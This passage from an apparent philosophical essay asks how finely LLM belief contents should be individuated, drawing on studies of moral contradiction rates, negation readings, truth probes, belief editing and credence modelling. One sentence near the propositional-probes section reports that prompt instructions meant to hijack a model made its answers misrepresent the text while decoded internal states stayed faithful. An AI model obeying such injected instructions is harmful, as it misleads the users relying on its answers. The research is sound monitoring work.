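Someone who treated contents as sets of worlds would also remove some of the 2,612 constraints. "If X is a dog, X has a tail" is a useful generalisation, but some dogs have no tail, so a system that believes Rex is a tailless dog is not inconsistent. Kassner and colleagues recognise that such rules have exceptions and assign weights to the rules. Their score therefore measures both whether a system's beliefs can all be true and how closely they fit ordinary expectations.

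### Moral answers translated into logic

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, tested whether models apply a moral outlook consistently. In one of their four scenarios, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts from each of three moral outlooks. They gave the prompts to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated the responses into modal logic with the help of Gemini and human annotators, and compared them in pairs.

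They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate, seven conflicts in nine pairs, comes from the dementia scenario with prompts that appealed to duties. Across all scenarios and outlooks, their tables show 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18%.

Several of the seven conflicts depend on how the translation individuates contents. In one response, Llama wrote that the correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that correctness depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term consequences. The translation turned "depends on" into "if and only if", so the two conditions would have to be equivalent. Nokhiz and colleagues counted a conflict because the conditions are "not semantically identical".

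Conditions can be equivalent without having the same content. Both formulas are true if the choice is correct and both conditions hold, so they don't contradict each other on any of the six accounts. All three conflicts for Llama in this scenario have the same form. The translation also uses one symbol throughout for whether the choice is correct, although the first prompt asked whether it was right to lie and the second asked whether it was right to tell the truth.

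The formulas would conflict if each were a definition of correctness, because two definitions of the same thing conflict if they state different conditions. Under a finer account of content, more conditions count as different, so there could be more conflicts of this kind. This doesn't contradict the result about refinement, which covers only cases where a model accepts and denies the same content. Here the fault would be that two contents differ when they should be the same.

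Two other conflicts, one for GPT and one for Mistral, depend on treating differently worded predicates as equivalent. For Mistral, the analysis assumes that respecting the mother's right to the truth and telling her the truth are the same duty. Someone who treats contents as sets of possible worlds would have to show that nobody could do one without the other. That seems false, since a person can respect someone's right to know by letting them decide whether to ask.

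The strongest candidate for a contradiction comes from GPT, which wrote in one response that a strict Kantian ethic condemns any lie, and in another that Kantian ethics can permit a lie when the patient lacks capacity. These statements conflict only if "strict Kantian" and "Kantian" stand for the same view. In all three of its responses, GPT still favoured the mother's comfort over insisting on the truth.

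The translation can also miss conflicts. When a prompt described equal funding for library branches as fair, Llama answered that it was more defensible to prioritise busy branches. When another prompt described expanding only busy branches as discrimination, Llama recommended equal funding. Nokhiz and colleagues counted no conflict between these apparently opposite recommendations because the translation used separate, unconnected predicates for "morally defensible" and "morally justifiable". A tester who took these to be the same evaluation would probably have counted a reversal.

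If contents were bare sentences, the test would find none of the seven conflicts in the dementia scenario, because no model affirmed and denied the same sentence. A high rate of contradiction in a study like this may therefore reflect decisions about translation as much as the model's moral views.

### One sentence with four answers

So far the question has been whether different sentences share a content. The reverse problem arises when one sentence has several contents. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow different readings of "not". Consider four rules:

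- *a* is true if *b* is true.
- *b* is true if *c* is not true.
- *c* is true if *d* is not true.
- *d* is true if *b* is not true.

Is *a* true? In one family of readings, we look for a stable set, which contains exactly the claims that the rules support if whatever is outside the set is not true. Suppose *b* is in the set. Then *c* must be outside it, so *d* must be in it. But *d* is supported only if *b* is outside. Supposing that *b* is outside leads to a similar contradiction, so there is no stable set. The correct answer depends on the reading:

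| Reading | Rule for answering | Is *a* true? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | yes if *a* is in at least one stable set | no |
| Sceptical | yes if *a* is in every stable set | yes, because there are none |
| Well-founded | allow a third value for claims caught in a loop | undefined |
| Failure to prove | treat "not *c*" as true if every attempt to prove *c* fails | no answer, because the attempt never ends |

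A model that answers yes on the sceptical reading and no on the credulous one is right both times. A tester who individuates contents by sentences alone would wrongly count a contradiction, because the model has given opposite answers to the same words. To apply the result about refinement here, we have to assign contents to sentences together with their readings, since assigning them to sentences alone would merge different contents.

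Bao and colleagues gave six models 120 sets of rules of this general kind. When the prompt specified the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. The older o4-mini did nearly as well, except on the well-founded reading, where it scored 81%. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

When the prompt did not specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers for all 120 sets of rules. They gave a definite answer only if the loop had at least one consistent solution and all such solutions gave that answer. Otherwise they said the answer could not be determined. This policy matches none of the four readings, so a tester who marked the answers by any one of them would find errors, even though the models could be following a coherent reading of their own.

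The study also shuffled the order of the rules, which should make no difference to the answers. In 160 combinations of rules and instructions, each shown in four orders, the open models changed their answers in 54–67% of cases. The figure was 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Changing the order of the rules is like changing "A and B" to "B and A", so it changes the content only on a strict structured account or if contents are bare sentences. On the other accounts, a model that changes its answer has treated the same content in two ways. Individuating contents more finely changes how we describe the open models' mistake, but their wrong answers are still wrong because the rules support the same answer in every order.

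## Which account of content suits a language model

The choice between coarse and fine contents changes how we describe a model's mistakes, so it would help to have a reason for choosing one that is specific to language models. That reason might come from why we attribute beliefs to models, what researchers find inside them, or how well the attributions predict what models do.

### What the attribution is for

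Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state of a model deserves to be called a belief. They are looking for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model outputs. They propose four criteria, which a mechanism can meet to different degrees:

- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer.
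- *Coherence*: the marks are roughly consistent, extend to logical combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a rewording preserves the meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the marks, so that switching them from true to false makes its answers worse.

In their example, they want a method of measuring belief to give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both describe the same state of affairs.

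One of their reasons for requiring coherence is that theories of rational belief assign credences to a whole system of propositions and require those credences to obey the laws of probability. Another is that a good measurement of an attitude gives the same result when the method changes slightly, for instance when someone reverses the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French". They also want to understand the model as having roughly one view of the world. If it were confident that seven is larger than two, but not that two is smaller than or equal to seven, it would be unclear what it believed.

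This seems to favour coarse contents, since what matters is the state of the world a sentence describes. But a defender of fine contents can accept the results and explain them differently. Perhaps the two sentences about the cup and the dog differ in content, and a reasonable believer who understands both gives them equal credence because each obviously entails the other.

Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons don't rule out this reply. As they note, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" doesn't make the two sentences equivalent. So the laws of probability, applied to sentences, don't require equal credences in them. The laws would require equal credences if credences applied to sets of possible worlds, but a defender of fine contents denies that credences apply to such sets. The point about measurement assumes that the two sentences measure the same attitude, which is also in dispute. And a model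 can have a single view of the world as long as its beliefs fit together, however many contents those beliefs have.

The coarse account would also make the coherence requirement too strong. "Seven is larger than two" and "17 × 23 = 391" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same coarse content. A model that marked the first as true would therefore have to mark the second as true, even without doing the calculation. The requirement is more reasonable if it covers only rewordings that anyone who understands both sentences can recognise as equivalent, but that is close to Frege's test for sameness of content.

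### What probes find

Researchers use probes to look for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence. A probe is a small classifier trained to sort true sentences from false ones using only those activations.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did this well, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences Azaria and Mitchell used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even if the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

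Even the coarse account gives a sentence and its negation different contents, because they have opposite truth values. The probes' failure therefore isn't evidence for fine contents, and showed only that the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that a probe's success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that it also depends on the layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, as if it registered only whether the city and the country belonged together. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well.

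Probes did much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues scored them by how often they ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

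On the coarse account, all true equations have the same content. If the model represented that content in a single way, a probe that detected it in one true equation should detect it in all of them. However, a defender of the coarse account can say that the probe instead tested whether the model had worked out that a particular string of symbols expresses a truth. The models were also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes could detect only linear patterns.

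Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested rewording more directly. They added typing errors to statements, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the results don't just reflect old probes failing on new text. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, the less the statements resembled ordinary training text, the worse the probes separated true from false. In a Llama model, this happened even with questions it had answered correctly in their usual form.

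If this kind of sensitivity showed a difference in content, a typing error could create a new belief, and any two different sentences would have different contents. A better explanation is that the model has more difficulty identifying the claim an unusual sentence expresses. For the same reason, different activations for the cup sentence and the dog sentence would not be enough to show that their contents differ.

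### Reading propositions from activations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to explain what AI systems do in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, since "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" both involve the concepts of killing and humans. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

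Anyone who kept such a log would need a rule for individuating contents, for example to decide whether a belief about where the cup and the dog are takes up one entry or two. Chalmers also notes that a system that believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which would make the log infinitely long. He suggests recording only active judgements or the most important attitudes. He describes structured propositions as a standard view of content, but allows that the content of a map-like representation could be a set of possible worlds.

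According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents appeal to the information the state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. A state carries information about whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Stalnaker's causal argument implies that information cannot distinguish between necessarily equivalent contents. Probes for truth have the same limitation because researchers train them on truth values, which are always the same for necessarily equivalent sentences.

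How a model uses sentences can distinguish equivalent contents, because the model may draw different conclusions from two equivalent sentences. Experiments that edit a model's beliefs rely on use. In one that Chalmers describes, researchers changed the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit affected more than one sentence, since the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It also handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that this method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

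These results show that the effect of an edit can depend on the direction of a question and on particular words, but not that the model had several different beliefs before the edit. If someone corrects only one of two copies of a map, the copies will differ, even though they had the same content before. A model may likewise have stored the same content in two places.

Other researchers try to recover the structure of a claim. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) aim to decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist". As Chalmers explains, some probes identify the names and other terms, and a "binding" probe identifies which belong together. This works because one part of the model's activations has similar values for terms that belong together.

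Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. This is evidence against treating every sentence as having its own content, at least for simple facts like these. It also suggests that the model's representations have parts, but their contents need not. The claims that Greg is the nurse and that Laura is the nurse are true in different worlds, so coarse contents can distinguish them too.

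A more informative test would use "Greg is to the right of Laura" and "Laura is to the left of Greg". Even then, the result could depend on the researchers' notation, because a probe given only the relation RightOf would have to output RightOf(Greg, Laura) for both sentences.

Internal states may need a different rule from stated beliefs. Feng and colleagues found three settings in which the model's answers misrepresented the text while the propositions decoded from its internal states remained faithful to it. In one of these settings, the prompt contained instructions meant to hijack the model.

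### Why behaviour may have to come first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should study how models behave across many contexts before looking for beliefs inside them. They compare this to studying flight, where nobody would conclude from an ostrich feather alone that birds can fly, but someone who has watched birds flap their wings knows what to look for in a feather.

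Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance changes with practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. A probe trained on true and false sentences might detect either. They think current probes would also struggle to detect fragmented beliefs, since each context may bring out a different one.

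This is a good objection to most existing probe experiments, but researchers could apply probes while varying the stakes and the context. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself. Researchers would still have to use behaviour to guide the design, because they have to decide which changes of context should leave a belief unchanged.

### One degree of belief, sixteen responses

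Smolin and Wilder provide behavioural evidence of this kind. Their 500 cases in each area concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and whether the average outcome of a survey experiment was higher in condition A than in condition B. For each case, they asked nine models for 16 responses:

- three reports of how likely the event was: a number, a range and a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely"
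- one ordinary decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient
- four decisions in which the prompt stated how probable the event had to be before the model should act
- four decisions about whether to accept a bet on the event
- four decisions in which missing the event was a stated number of times as costly as a false alarm.

The last three groups matched one another. For example, if missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to act when the probability of disease is at least one third. The same policy is best for a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise.

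Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief, *z*, for each case. If the relation between *z* and the responses could take any form, one number could encode any behaviour at all, so they restricted it. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed:

logit P(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and β*ⱼ* > 0

A higher degree of belief therefore always makes a yes more likely. The constants α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* are the same for every decision of a given type. Suppose a model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is one third. If β is 1, increasing *z* to 0.5 raises the probability of a yes only to 67%. If β is 5, the same increase raises the probability to 97%, so the model behaves almost as if it were applying a fixed threshold.

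To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, which is how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower.

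For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the responses together. Predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder tested the method on a type of decision or a subject it had not been fitted to. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Adding a second underlying number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

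Smolin and Wilder varied how bad a mistake would be, so their results bear on Friedman and Duede's question about acceptance. A single degree of belief, combined with different thresholds for acting, predicted the strongest models' decisions well, so there is little need to suppose that these models also had a state of acceptance that changed with the stakes.

The results provide much less evidence about whether contents are coarse. The prompts varied what the model had to do with its belief, but every prompt about a patient described the same possibility in nearly the same words, "this patient has chronic kidney disease". Someone who holds that contents are structured, include a topic or depend on modes of presentation would therefore also expect one degree of belief to guide all 16 responses.

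The forecasting task could provide a better test. A researcher could collect every response twice, asking once whether the average is higher in condition A than in condition B, and once whether it is lower in condition B than in condition A. They could then compare predictions based on one degree of belief with predictions based on two.

| Answers to the two wordings | Best explanation |
|---|---|
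| One degree of belief predicts both equally well | no need to distinguish two contents |
| One wording gets fewer yeses in every experiment | a bias about the wording, which α*ⱼ* can absorb |
| Differences vary between experiments and change on repetition | chance |
| Differences vary between experiments and recur on repetition | two contents, or one content in two fragments |

Even the last result would not refute the coarse account if different fragments guided the answers to "higher" and "lower". But if a single degree of belief predicted both sets of answers, the finer distinction would not be needed to predict answers in this task.

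Mathematics is a harder case for predicting behaviour from coarse contents. On the coarse account, a model with coherent credences has a credence of 1 in every true equation, so its credences don't indicate which equations it will get wrong. An observer would need a separate number for each equation. A defender of fine contents and Stalnaker could make the same predictions from these numbers, but the former would call them credences in different mathematical propositions, and Stalnaker would call them credences about what different sentences express.

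### Whether there is a fact about the grain

Perhaps nothing about a model determines how finely its beliefs distinguish contents. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take an interpretationist view of belief and point out that several attributions may predict a system's behaviour equally well. There may then be no further fact about which attribution is correct.

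Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office without their keycard and says they left it at home. Many propositions could describe this belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the cupboard, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper truth about exactly which of them the person believes.

In the keycard case, the candidate contents are true in different possible worlds, so further behaviour could narrow them down. If the person later goes straight to the cupboard, they probably believed that the card was there. Stalnaker's argument from action implies that such behaviour could not distinguish necessarily equivalent contents. Only responses to words could, and those also depend on how the model understands the words. If predicting behaviour is all there is to having a belief, how finely a model's beliefs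 are individuated may therefore be even less determinate than where the person believed the keycard was.

Chalmers is more optimistic about finding definite answers. He thinks a complete theory of what gives internal states their content, combined with what we can know about an AI system's computations and environment, ought to determine its attitudes. But nobody has such a theory, and he acknowledges that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. We can't yet tell whether there is no fact about the grain of a model's beliefs or only no agreed way to discover it.

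How finely an observer distinguishes the contents of stated beliefs can depend on the observer's purpose, because an observer attributes these beliefs to describe a model's answers. Chalmers similarly thinks that one system can have several useful explanations. He also distinguishes content that depends on the environment from "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. For example, an observer could describe a belief about water as a belief about "the clear liquid around here". Similarly, an observer could attribute to a model beliefs about "the author called Mark Twain" and "the man called Samuel Clemens" to explain why it answers questions about them differently.

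| Purpose | What the observer needs to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Warning users that two answers cannot both be true | the worlds in which the answers are true |
| Predicting which questions a model will get wrong | wording, language and the direction of the question |
| Finding out whether a model knows that two names belong to one person | ways of thinking of the person |
| Checking whether a reply answers the question | subject matter |

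Research on internal states has reached a similar position on how general a representation of truth should be. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general and domain-specific representations of truth. The general ones let researchers detect falsehoods across many subjects, but the domain-specific ones work better for changing what a model does. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, meant to make a representation useful to the people studying the model.

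An observer who lets their purpose determine how finely to distinguish beliefs can make mistakes by changing purpose halfway through an argument. Suppose they attribute to a model the belief that the cup is to the right of the dog. On the coarse account, the model also believes that the dog is to the left of the cup. But the observer can't infer that the model will say yes when asked whether the dog is to the left of the cup, because the answer depends on how the model handles the wording. Similarly, a developer who has promised that a model will give the same answer to equivalent questions should not adopt a finer account after the model fails to do so.
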